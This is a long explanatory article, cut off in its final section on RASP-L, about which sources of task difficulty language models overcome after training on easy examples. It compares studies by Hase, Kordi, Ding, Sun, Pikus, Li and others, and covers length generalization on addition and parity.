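# Sources of Task Difficulty and Which Ones Language Models Overcome After Training on Easy Examples

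## What makes a task difficult, and how to test learning from easy examples

Easy-to-hard generalization is an improvement on hard test examples after training only on easy ones. For example, a language model trained on secondary-school physics questions might then answer more university questions correctly. This matters in practice because the people who write answers for training data (the "labels") are usually right about easy questions but take longer and make more mistakes on hard ones.

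*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that people who hold a PhD or are studying for one can err on as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems, even though those problems have objective answers. Expert time is also expensive. On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tally of advertised pay by the job board AITraining.jobs, put the top platform's rate for training work in law, medicine and finance at $300 an hour, though the lowest-paying platform offered only $24. If easy examples provided most of the benefit of hard ones, a developer could save much of that money. In some fields nobody can label the hard cases reliably at any price, so developers have to rely on easy ones. AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for the wider problem of giving a model a good training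 signal when people struggle to judge whether its output is correct.

### Six sources of difficulty

"Hard" covers several different things, and training need not help equally with all of them. A source of difficulty is the feature of a task that causes failure. Six of them recur in research on language models:

- A rare fact, such as the name of the architect who designed a small town's library. The question takes one step, but very little text contains the answer.
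- More steps. A model that adds two three-digit numbers correctly may fail to add twenty of them, although each step is the same.
- A new combination of skills. A model may have practised converting currencies and calculating compound interest, but never both in one problem.
- An ambiguous request. Told to "move the meeting forward an hour", some people would make it earlier and others later.
- Misleading wording. A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and 9 in the afternoon, and 4 of the afternoon loaves are rye. How many did the baker sell? The 4 is irrelevant, but it invites a subtraction.
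- A conflict of values. A grieving friend asks whether their late father's novel is any good, and it isn't. Honesty favours one reply and kindness another.

One question can combine several of these sources of difficulty. Suppose a charity saved £15 a year, starting the year after the Bell Rock lighthouse, off the east coast of Scotland, was first lit, up to and including 1850. It then divided the total equally among five schools. How much did each school receive? The lighthouse was first lit in 1811, so the charity saved for 39 years. That makes £585, or £117 per school. A model that takes the year to be 1810 but calculates correctly will answer £120. A model that has the right year but miscalculates 39 times 15 as 575 will answer £115. Both answers score zero. Practice on short word problems might fix the multiplication error, but it would not correct the date. To find out which error a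 model made, an experimenter has to test for them separately, for instance by including the year in the question or by asking only for the year.

The same method works for other sources of difficulty. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) made ambiguous questions by removing the context that settled the meaning of clear ones, so that a model would have to ask for clarification.

Standard tests often mix several sources of difficulty. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) replace the single difficulty score with ratings of each test question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. In their comparison, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 61.8% on the easier part of OlymMATH, a set of competition mathematics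 problems. Although the scores were similar, they rated GPQA as demanding less reasoning and far more scientific knowledge. Another language model, GPT-4o, produced the ratings using written rubrics, but they agreed well with the consensus of five human raters.

A task can also become more difficult without any part of it becoming harder. In the 2025 preprint of the same title, Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will pass only about 60% of such exercises.

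Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) find in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* that human measures of difficulty, such as grade level, correlate only weakly with which questions language models get wrong. A training set that people label "easy" may therefore not be easy for the model trained on it.

### How the models learn

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. It gets most of its factual knowledge from this stage. The result is a base model, which developers then train further on particular tasks.

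Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further by imitation. The developer supplies answers or worked solutions, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make those answers more probable. Many experiments use a lighter method, in-context learning, in which the experimenter places a few solved examples in the prompt and leaves the parameters unchanged. Hase and colleagues count this as a form of training, so a model described as "trained" on ten examples may only have seen them in its prompt.

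Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works by trial and error. The model produces attempts at a problem, a program scores each one, and the algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the program computes the score by checking whether a mathematical answer matches or a piece of code passes its tests. The older alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as the dominant approach for models that reason at length. Developers don't have to write out solutions, but somebody still has to provide the correct answer or the test. The method fits badly where no program can check the answer, so it suits arithmetic far better than ambiguous requests or conflicts of values.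 It also needs some successes to work with. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the scores are zero and give the algorithm no basis for making one attempt more probable than another, which is one more reason to begin with easy problems.

A chain of thought consists of the intermediate reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. In the lighthouse problem, these would be the year, the 39 years of saving and the total of £585. Fine-tuning can train a model to imitate such steps, while reinforcement learning can reward the final answer alone and leave the model to find steps that lead to it.

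The training distribution is the range of examples a model learns from and how often each kind occurs. The test distribution is the same thing for the examples used to evaluate the model. Easy-to-hard experiments deliberately make the two differ. One simple case in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) is to train on planning problems with three steps and test on problems with five. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) defines the generalization gap in such experiments as average accuracy at the difficulty levels in the training data minus average accuracy at higher levels. This gap can grow even when a model improves on hard problems. For example, if training raises accuracy from 70% to 95% on easy problems and from 30% to 45% on hard ones, the gap grows from 40 points to 50.

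### The three-way comparison

To find out how much easy examples help, one needs something to compare them with. Hase and colleagues take one model and one set of hard test questions and measure accuracy under three conditions. In the first the model has no training on the task, which gives the zero-shot baseline. In the others it trains on easy examples, or on the same number of hard examples. They then calculate the supervision gap recovered:

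Supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Untrained) / (Hard − Untrained)

All three terms are scores on the hard test questions. Suppose the untrained model gets 50% of them right, the model trained on easy examples 58%, and the model trained on hard examples 60%. Easy training gained 8 points and hard training gained 10, so easy examples recovered 8/10, or 80%, of the gap. A ratio of 100% means easy examples are as useful as hard ones, 0% means they don't help on the hard questions, and a negative ratio means they lower the score. If easy training raised a model's score from 5% to 13% and hard training raised it to 15%, the ratio would also be 80%, but the model trained on easy examples would still get most of the questions wrong.

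The ratio becomes meaningless when hard training adds almost nothing. Suppose the untrained model scores 59% and the model trained on hard examples scores 60%. If the model trained on easy examples scores 61%, the ratio is 200%; if it scores 58%, the ratio is -100%. On a test of 400 questions, those two scores differ by twelve answers, and each has a sampling error of about 2.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The ratio is also misleading when hard training lowers the score. If the model scores 60% untrained, 56% after easy training and 58% after hard training, the ratio is -4/-2, or 200%, even though easy training made the model worse.

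Real estimates can be this imprecise. For one set of general-knowledge questions, Hase and colleagues report a ratio of 0.72 ± 0.93, which is consistent with easy training having no effect and with it beating hard training. A careful reader will want all three scores and their margins as well as the ratio. Kordi and colleagues report the gain over the zero-shot baseline, which can still be interpreted when it is near zero or negative.

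A low baseline causes a different problem, because some of the gain from any training may come from learning the answer format. Suppose that learning the format adds 40 points with either easy or hard examples, and that easy examples add 2 points of actual skill while hard ones add 10. Easy examples then achieve 42/50, or 84%, of the gain from hard ones, but only 20% of the gain in skill. This worry is realistic, since Llama-2-70b, the main model in Hase and colleagues' experiments, went from about 5% to 56% on school word problems once the prompt contained eight worked solutions. As a check, they gave models trivial questions in the right format, such as the colour of the sky on a sunny day. Scores still varied with the difficulty of the prompt examples, so format did not explain all of the gain, but they ran this check only on two other datasets, not on the word problems.

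The comparison is also limited to questions that people have managed to label, because the experimenter needs correct answers to score a model on hard questions. Statistical methods can't remove this limit, so applying the results to questions that nobody can label requires extrapolation.

Easy-to-hard generalization differs from weak-to-strong generalization. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studies the latter by training a strong model on a weaker model's partly wrong labels. Easy-to-hard training uses correct labels but leaves out the hard examples.

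### Teaching an ability and bringing one out

The hard score may rise because training taught the model something it lacked, or because training brought out ("elicited") an ability that the model already had from pretraining but did not use when asked plainly. Hase and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for their own results, and do not conclude that easy data taught the model entirely new skills.

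Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model already had an ability or learned it from the training examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden ability and an absent one can give the same score before training, and that accuracy can rise with more data in both cases. The two cases should differ in how much information the examples have to supply. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If it can already produce all of these, one example is enough to show which kind of reply the asker wants. If a model holds 1,024 equally likely rules for a task and a single example fits only one of them, that example removes ten bits of uncertainty about which rule applies.

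Teaching is slower. Donoway and colleagues model it as a coupon collector's problem, in which a learner draws concepts at random until it has seen each of *n* concepts at least once. This takes roughly *n* log *n* examples, or about 225 for fifty concepts. If one of the concepts never appears in the easy examples, drawing more of them will not teach it.

They turn this contrast into a measure, excess description length. For each training example, take the model's prediction error just before it learns from that example, subtract the final model's average error on new examples, and add up the differences:

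Excess description length = Σ (error before learning from example *i* − final test error)

"Error" means the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so the total is an amount of information, measured in bits. A few examples should remove most of the error if training brings out an ability the model already has, but if training teaches a new ability, examples can become more valuable as the learner nears full coverage of the concepts. These predictions come from deliberately simple models of learning. The measure also uses test examples from the training distribution, so by itself it does not show whether an ability extends to harder problems.

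Experiments suggest that much of fine-tuning consists of bringing out abilities the model already has. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. A hundred 16-bit numbers take up 200 bytes, roughly two sentences of plain text, which seems too little to hold a new skill. Recovering 95% of the gain took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny share of a model with billions.

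It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or better use of the ones it has. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small base model that solved 10.0% of 120 competition mathematics problems on an average attempt, and 19.3% after reinforcement learning. When they forced the base model to begin each answer with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, its score rose to 13.2%, which recovered 35% of the gain. They then let the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed. This affected about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain, calculated in the same way as supervision gap recovered. The base model could therefore already write nearly all of a successful solution, but it could not make the few decisive choices. Fixed rules for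 inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of those choices. Whether learning to make them counts as a new ability is partly a question of definition.

In the lighthouse problem, a model that stored the year 1811 during pretraining may still fail to produce it when asked, and practice on other questions could conceivably help with that. But if the model never stored the year, it cannot learn it from any number of examples about other subjects. It can still practice the multiplication procedure the problem requires on even the easiest word problems.

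## Exam questions of mixed difficulty and the studies that disagree about them

Most of the evidence on easy-to-hard generalization comes from exam questions, such as school science tests and mathematics competitions. These come with answers, and often with a grade level or difficulty rating, but many of them, like the lighthouse problem, are hard in more than one way. Researchers who trained language models on easy exam questions have reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Some found easy examples nearly as useful as hard ones. Others found that easy examples help little on much harder questions, or that hard examples are the only ones worth paying for. Part of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what each group called hard and what it compared.

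### School questions as training for harder ones

Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions from American schools, for students aged roughly 8 to 14. They also took high-school and college questions in mathematics, computer science and three natural sciences from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. StrategyQA contains yes/no trivia questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8K contains school word problems.

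One study measured hardness in seven ways: grade level, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required (from remembering to evaluating), question length, answer length, the number of reasoning steps, and how badly a group of smaller language models predicted the answer. These measures correlated only weakly with one another. Even so, accuracy was lower on the questions that almost any one of them rated as harder, so each seems to reflect some real difficulty.

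The main experiments placed eight or ten solved examples in the prompt of Llama-2-70b. The table gives the share of the supervision gap that easy examples recovered on hard test questions, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Questions | Easy training examples | Hard test questions | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| ARC | Lowest expert rating | Highest expert rating | 0.98 ± 0.36 |
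| ARC | Remembering, understanding | Analysing, evaluating | 1.00 ± 0.20 |
| MMLU | High school | College | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 0.72 ± 0.93 |
| GSM8K | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 |

These results are usually summarized as showing that easy examples recover 70% to 100% of the gap. The central estimates fit that range, but only the ARC estimates for grade level and type of thinking are at all precise. One reason for the imprecision is that the gap was small, which makes the fraction recovered unstable. Ten randomly chosen examples raised accuracy from 85.9% to 91.8% on ARC as a whole and from 48.3% to 56.8% on MMLU.

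The finding held across models and methods. On MMLU, the ratio was close to 100% for Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues also tested Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-72B. Fine-tuning on 160 examples gave ratios of 70% to 100% on every dataset except GSM8K, where easy examples did worse.

Examples may help less the easier they are compared with the test questions. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples in the prompt produced 74% of the improvement that college-level examples did. Third-grade examples produced 57%, which is still surprisingly high for questions written for nine-year-olds.

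Hase and colleagues think that easy examples bring out what the model learned in pretraining, and do so about equally well for easy and hard questions. They suggest that the model may have an internal representation of whether a statement is true, and that the examples lead it to answer from that representation. If so, the effect need not be limited to easy questions. This would also explain why older experiments with neural networks gave worse results, since those networks had learned much less beforehand.

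The models may simply have seen the test questions already. Hase and colleagues could not rule this out, and they suspect that Qwen-72B had trained on StrategyQA. A model that has memorised the answers to hard questions could give them after training on only easy examples.

They also found that if hard examples cost twice as much to label, easy examples more often than not gave higher accuracy on hard questions for the same money. On MMLU, easy examples also did better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Both comparisons used a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, so the results may not carry over to other methods.

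### Difficulty according to thousands of models

Kordi and colleagues argue that what people find hard is the wrong measure for language models. They took recorded answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran thousands of models on the same tests, and estimated the difficulty of each question with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

P(model *j* answers question *i* correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

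Here θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, the chance is 73%, and by two units, 88%. If ability falls short by two units, the chance is 12%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of right and wrong answers.

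When every model has answered every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as a count of how many models got each one wrong. So "hard" here means hard for most of the models on the leaderboard. Kordi and colleagues also tried formulas with more parameters, including one for lucky guesses, but these gave odd results, and one placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the scale. The simple ranking was very stable, and estimating it from a random quarter of the models gave almost the same order as using all of them.

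They ranked the questions in six datasets and divided each dataset into ten equal bins. The datasets were ARC, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles), MATH (competition problems) and MuSR (questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries). They fine-tuned a model on one bin at a time and tested it on the other nine. They did this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

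The gains were largest in bins close to the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved on easy questions after training on the easiest bin, but the gain shrank quickly as questions got harder and was small in the harder half. Training on the hardest bin of BIG-Bench Hard made the same model worse at easy questions. When training and test questions were far apart in difficulty, accuracy sometimes fell below the zero-shot baseline. ARC scores barely changed whichever bin the model trained on. On GSM8K, the Qwen2.5 models improved moderately across bins, but the Llama models mostly did not.

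Many of the individual scores are imprecise because the bins are small. A MuSR bin has only about 76 questions, and a GSM8K bin has about 132, which gives an accuracy near 50% a sampling error of more than 4 points. The stronger evidence comes from MMLU-Pro, which has about 1,200 questions per bin, and from the similar pattern across models.

Human measures of difficulty matched the bins poorly. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with Rasch difficulty in GSM8K but -0.08 in MATH. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relation.) The MATH figure may be low partly because Kordi and colleagues used only problems at Level 5, the highest level, which leaves less variation for a human measure to explain. But answer length had a correlation of 0.56 with difficulty on the same problems, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

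One ARC question is in the hardest bin even though it is at third-grade level. It asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. A high-school question, also in a hardest bin, asks for the minimum number of voters to poll for a given margin of error. The formula gives 1,536.64, which rounds up to 1,537, but 1,536 is also an option, so a model could know the statistics and still choose the wrong number.

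Wrong answer keys could make the questions in the hardest bins look harder than they are, because models that answered correctly would lose the mark. Label errors do tend to gather among the items that models find hardest to learn. Kordi and colleagues reviewed samples from the hardest bins by hand and found five mislabelled questions in GSM8K's hardest bin, fewer than 4% of it, and no sign of systematic mislabelling elsewhere. A perfect model would still score 96% with five wrong keys, so they cannot explain why the bin is so hard. However, the researchers did this check themselves, and answers to school word problems are much easier to confirm than answers to specialist questions in MMLU-Pro.

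### Why the two results differ

One explanation is that the difficulty gaps in Hase and colleagues' experiments were smaller than they look, which would have made them easier for models to generalize across. If step count only partly predicts what a model finds hard, some short problems will be hard for the model and some long ones will be easy. If step count and difficulty for models both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.49, the shortest 30% and the longest 30% of problems would be 2.3 standard deviations apart in length on average, but only about 1.1 apart in difficulty. The easiest and hardest of Kordi and colleagues' bins would be about 3.5 standard deviations apart in difficulty.

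This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Hase and colleagues also found high recovery with their seventh measure, which used the errors of smaller models. For that measure they compared the easiest and hardest 30% of questions, which is still a less extreme contrast than the easiest and hardest tenth.

The starting models differed too. Llama-2-70b was a base model, whereas Kordi and colleagues began with models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions and answer questions. If easy examples work by bringing out existing abilities, as Hase and colleagues propose, they should achieve little when a developer's training has already brought those abilities out. The near-zero gains on ARC fit this explanation.

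Fine-tuning can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues trained models on the human-written solutions supplied with MATH, every model fell well below its zero-shot score, so they had to replace those solutions with correct ones written by language models. Some of the drops on other datasets may have a similar cause, such as a change in the style or length of the model's reasoning. Putting examples in the prompt carries less of this risk because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

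The most important difference is that Hase and colleagues divide the gain from easy examples by the gain from hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues report the gain itself. If easy and hard examples both add one point, the ratio is 100%, but the gain is close to zero. Kordi and colleagues' gains can't be converted into ratios because they don't report how a model scores on the bin it trained on. They took the training and test questions from the same collection, so such a score would partly measure memory. The conversion would require training a model on some of the questions in a bin and testing it on the rest.

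Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) came closer to this in *Easy2Hard-Bench* by keeping training and test questions separate. They rated competition mathematics problems by the share of students who solved them, chess puzzles by the strength of the players who solved or failed them, and GSM8K problems by leaderboard results. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the two sets of mathematics problems. For the puzzles, they fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model that had already been trained on chess games. For each set, they trained separately on each of seven difficulty levels.

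The models generally did best on test questions of similar difficulty to those they had trained on, which supports Kordi and colleagues' pattern. For the chess model, the benefit extended to questions further from the training difficulty. But models trained on the hardest mathematics problems did much worse than one trained on a random mixture. Ding and colleagues measured every gain against the model trained on that mixture instead of an untrained model, so a negative figure in their results does not mean that training did harm.

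They also found more agreement between people and models about what is hard. Volunteers who compared pairs of problems agreed with the model-based ranking 94% of the time for GSM8K, but only 74% of the time for ARC. Kordi and colleagues point out that Ding and colleagues chose models whose rankings matched human judgements, so some of the agreement resulted from that choice.

All three groups found that training helps less as the test questions get further in difficulty from the training questions, but they disagree about how steeply the benefit declines. To settle this, a study would need to start with the same models, use the same bins, and hold back some questions in each bin for testing. MMLU-Pro is large enough for this, since splitting each bin in half would leave about 600 questions for training and 600 for testing.

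### Graders trained on easier problems

In the studies so far, the trained model answered the hard questions itself. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained a second model (a "reward model") to grade proposed solutions. They reasoned that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, so a grader might transfer to hard problems better than a solver does.

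One study used the MATH competition problems, treating levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. A grader learned from the easy problems to judge whether each step of a solution was correct. It could then help with hard problems by choosing among several solutions or by supplying the reward in reinforcement learning.

In weighted voting, a solver writes many solutions, a grader scores each one, and the final answer with the highest total score is chosen. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and receive scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, while two give the answer 15 and receive 0.8 and 0.7. Majority voting would choose 12, but weighted voting chooses 15, by 1.5 to 0.7. Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and by more on hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem and a grader to choose among them, their 34-billion-parameter model reached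 52.5% on a test that covered all five levels. Majority voting over 256 solutions from a solver trained on easy problems reached at most 46.0%, although part of that difference may come from the larger number of solutions used with the grader.

A grader also helped with programming. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on introductory exercises and trained a grader on the same exercises. On harder problems like those in job interviews, a single attempt passed all the tests 3.3% of the time. When the grader chose the best of 16 attempts, this rose to 10.7%. On 100 competition problems, the number solved rose from zero to three.

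Solvers trained on easy problems did transfer to some extent in this work, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that they do not. On all five levels together, the 34-billion-parameter solver scored 24.8% after training on easy problems and 25.6% after training on the full range. With better-written solutions, the scores were 32.2% and 35.4%. A 7-billion-parameter solver trained only on easy problems got 14.9% of the hard ones right, compared with 13.7% for one trained on every level.

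The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker than that from voting. On the 262 hard problems, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter solver scored 12.2%. Reinforcement learning on easy problems, with rewards for correct final answers, raised this to 14.1%. Adding the grader and the hard questions (without their answers) raised it to 14.9%, a difference of two problems. Most of the improvement was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4%.

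Including hard questions didn't always help, either. With a different algorithm, direct preference optimisation, it lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%. Sun and colleagues also chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on separate problems from all five levels, so answers to hard problems influenced which version of the model they kept, even though the solver and grader never trained on such answers. A developer without reliable answers to hard problems could not do this.

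A grader's success might depend on why a problem is hard. If the hard part is finding the right next step, the step may be easy to recognise once someone has written it down. A grader that has learned to check algebra on easy problems can check the same algebra in a harder solution. But if the step relies on an obscure theorem, the grader may be no better than the solver at judging whether the theorem is true.

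### The case for hard examples

Three further studies seem relevant to whether developers should buy hard data. In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote pairs of questions in which the hard one requires everything the easy one does and more. In one pair, John has two houses with three bedrooms each. The easy question asks how many bedrooms there are. The hard question adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are.

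They calculated a consistency score from these pairs, the probability that a model answers the easy question correctly given that it has answered the hard one correctly. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 87.4% in mathematics, so when it solved a hard problem, it still failed the easier version about one time in eight. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,500 GSM8K problems and varied the proportion of hard ones. Consistency generally rose with more hard data, although a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy problems did better than hard problems alone.

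This does not contradict Hase and colleagues, who measured something else. A model can be very consistent and still fail most hard questions, since the score is calculated only from the hard questions it gets right. Yang and colleagues show that hard training data can make a model more dependable on easy questions, which is the reverse of easy-to-hard generalization.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) make the strongest claim for hard data in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. They used group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, and the algorithm compares each solution's reward with the group's average. If six of eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.75, so each correct solution gets +0.25 and each wrong one gets -0.75. If all eight are correct, every solution gets zero and the model learns nothing from that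 problem.

Pikus and colleagues let each model attempt every GSM8K training problem five times, then trained it on either the 10% it solved most often or the 10% it solved least often. Qwen3-4B gained 3.5 points on the ordinary GSM8K test after training on the easiest problems and 34.2 after training on the hardest. For Qwen3-14B, the gains were 8.3 and 39.4 points. They suggest the easy problems helped less because the models soon solved them every time. With Qwen3-4B, 3.7% of training steps on easy problems produced both right and wrong solutions, compared with 34.1% on hard ones.

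The weaker Llama 3.1 8B gained 36.5 points from easy problems and 40.3 from hard ones. Its easy problems still produced mixed results in 21% of training steps, so the gain depended on whether the model still had something to get wrong. Even the "hardest" problems were probably within the models' reach, since a model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing it five times in a row. Some of the early failures may also have been unfinished or incorrectly formatted answers, and easy problems offer little practice in correcting mistakes the model doesn't make on them.

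These gains are on a test of ordinary difficulty, so they do not show how well either kind of training works on hard questions. Pikus and colleagues tested this only once, on 15 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. With eight attempts at each problem, Qwen3-4B solved five before this training, five after training on easy problems, and six after training on hard ones. A difference of one problem is very little evidence that hard training data generalises better.

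A different training method almost removes the advantage of hard problems. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a solution and training moves its probability for each token toward the teacher model's. The student can therefore learn even from a problem it already solves, because the teacher may assign higher probability to a different way of reasoning.

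They trained students on 25,000 problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts, 25,000 that it never solved, or 25,000 chosen at random. The students had nearly identical average accuracy across six mathematics tests, ranging from moderately difficult to olympiad level. Training on GSM8K's school problems alone achieved more than 80% of the gain from the usual mixture. Difficulty for the student also mattered little. When Li and colleagues removed problems that the student already solved every time, average accuracy rose by only 0.6 points for one student and 0.4 for another.

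These results are closer to those of Hase and colleagues than to those of Pikus and colleagues. Easy problems that provide no signal for reinforcement learning can still be useful when a teacher gives feedback on every token. But the method requires a teacher that reasons better than the student, so it cannot improve a model for which no such teacher exists. A 7-billion-parameter student also learned more from a weaker teacher built on the same base model as the student than from a stronger one built on a different base model. Li and colleagues suggest that related models are more compatible, which would make it easier for the student to adopt the teacher's reasoning as a whole.

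### What a single difficulty score leaves out

Better measurement of difficulty would remove some of these disagreements, but it would not show which kinds of difficulty a model overcomes. A bin of 100 hard questions might contain 50 that require a rare fact and 50 that require a long calculation. Suppose a model gets 20% of each kind right at first, and after training on easy questions it still gets 20% of the fact questions right but 40% of the calculations. Its score on the bin rises from 20% to 30%, which looks like a modest improvement on hard questions in general. If only ten of the 100 questions had required a rare fact, the same model's score would have risen from 20% to 38%. Two researchers using different exams could therefore disagree about how well training on easy questions works, even though the model had learned the same thing.

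The Rasch model cannot detect that different questions are hard for different language models, because it gives each question one difficulty and each language model one ability. This means that if one question is harder than another, it is harder for every language model. That is false if one language model recalls chemistry well but calculates badly and another does the opposite. The two may have the same overall score but fail on different questions.

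Yang and colleagues found several kinds of mistake among the easy questions that GPT-4 was more likely to fail than their harder versions. GPT-4 used an irrelevant piece of information, took a number from the wrong day of the week, misread what the question was asking for, started a count from day one instead of day zero, and made an arithmetic error. Practice on easy problems might correct some of these mistakes but not others.

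Researchers could use Zhou and colleagues' 18 rating scales to separate demands such as knowledge and reasoning in existing exams. They could compare questions that need similar amounts of knowledge but different amounts of reasoning, and see which ones models answer better after training on easy examples. They could also hold reasoning steady and vary knowledge.

There may be few suitable matches, because college questions tend to require both more knowledge and more reasoning than school questions. A rating also describes what a question demands of anyone who attempts it, not which demand caused a particular model to fail. A more direct method is to write questions in which only one demand increases, for instance by asking a model to repeat the same simple operation an increasing number of times.

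## The same procedure repeated more times than in training

Anyone who can add two three-digit numbers on paper can also add two thirty-digit numbers. The longer sum takes more time and gives more chances for mistakes, but every column works the same way. Because only the number of steps makes such problems harder, they can show whether a model has learned a procedure or only something that gives the same answers on short examples. Success on inputs or step counts larger than any in the training data is called length generalization.

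Researchers often test this with addition and with parity, the task of deciding whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. A person would go along the row and switch between "even" and "odd" at every 1. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, from scratch on each task, using examples of every length up to a maximum. On inputs five or more tokens longer than that maximum, the networks did no better than chance.

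Transformers generalized much further on other procedures. Those trained to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100. Others were trained to name the most frequent of 52 possible symbols in sequences of up to 10, and the median network was right half the time on sequences of 60. So transformers can generalize to longer inputs, and something about addition and parity must make it harder.

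### Why a longer sum fails

To add 381 and 619, we start from the right, where 1 + 9 makes 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The next column, 8 + 1 + 1, also makes 10, as does the last, 3 + 6 + 1, which gives 1000. If the second number were 618, the answer would be 999, so changing only the last digit of the problem changes every digit of the answer.

A language model normally writes the answer to an addition problem from left to right, so before it writes the first digit, it must work out whether a carry will arrive from the far right. In a thirty-digit sum, that carry may pass through thirty columns. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the number of sequential operations it can do before writing a token does not grow with the length of the sum.

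It also has to match the two digits in each column. In "381+619", these digits are four places apart, while in a sum of two five-digit numbers they are six places apart. A network that saw only three-digit sums could get them all right by looking four places back, and would then pair the wrong digits in a longer sum. Training on several lengths rules out this shortcut, but the network still has to calculate the right distance from the length of the input, and transformers are bad at learning such calculations. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues shifted the examples around during training so that the networks practised with every position, so unfamiliar positions do not explain the failure here.

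Changing the format makes both problems easier. For example, the sum 54 + 37 can be written as "a5b4 + a3b7", with the answer "b1a9" giving the last digit first. The letters let the network match digits by label, and the reversed order lets it handle each carry as it comes up. With both changes, most networks whose longest training sums had at least 40 digits were perfect on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. With the letters but the usual digit order, the networks could do longer random sums but failed on longer sums with long carries.

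Random sums are easier because long carries are rare in them. A column passes on a carry from its right only if its own two digits add up to 9, as 10 of the 100 possible pairs do. The chance that three particular columns in a row all do this is one in a thousand. A network can therefore get almost every training sum right with the shortcut of looking just a few columns to the right. When Zhou, Bradley and colleagues chose training sums so that short and long carries were equally common, networks with the letter labels learned to do longer sums even in the usual order. The random training sums had been part of the problem, because the shortcut worked on nearly all of them.

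Parity is difficult because the running state, "even so far" or "odd so far", does not appear in the input. The researchers had the network write this state down after each 1, again with letter labels. When the longest training rows had at least 35 digits, most networks then made no errors on rows of 50. But for the task of finding the most frequent symbol, writing down a set of intermediate steps that would seem natural to a person lowered accuracy on longer inputs.

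### From a conjecture to a theorem

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues propose a general rule for which procedures extend to longer inputs. The rule relies on RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A RASP program can apply the same operation to every token, or collect information from earlier tokens that meet some condition, but it cannot contain loops. Their version, RASP-L (the L is for "learnable"), also restricts what a program can do with positions: it can check which of two positions comes first, or move one place along, but it cannot calculate the midpoint of the input.

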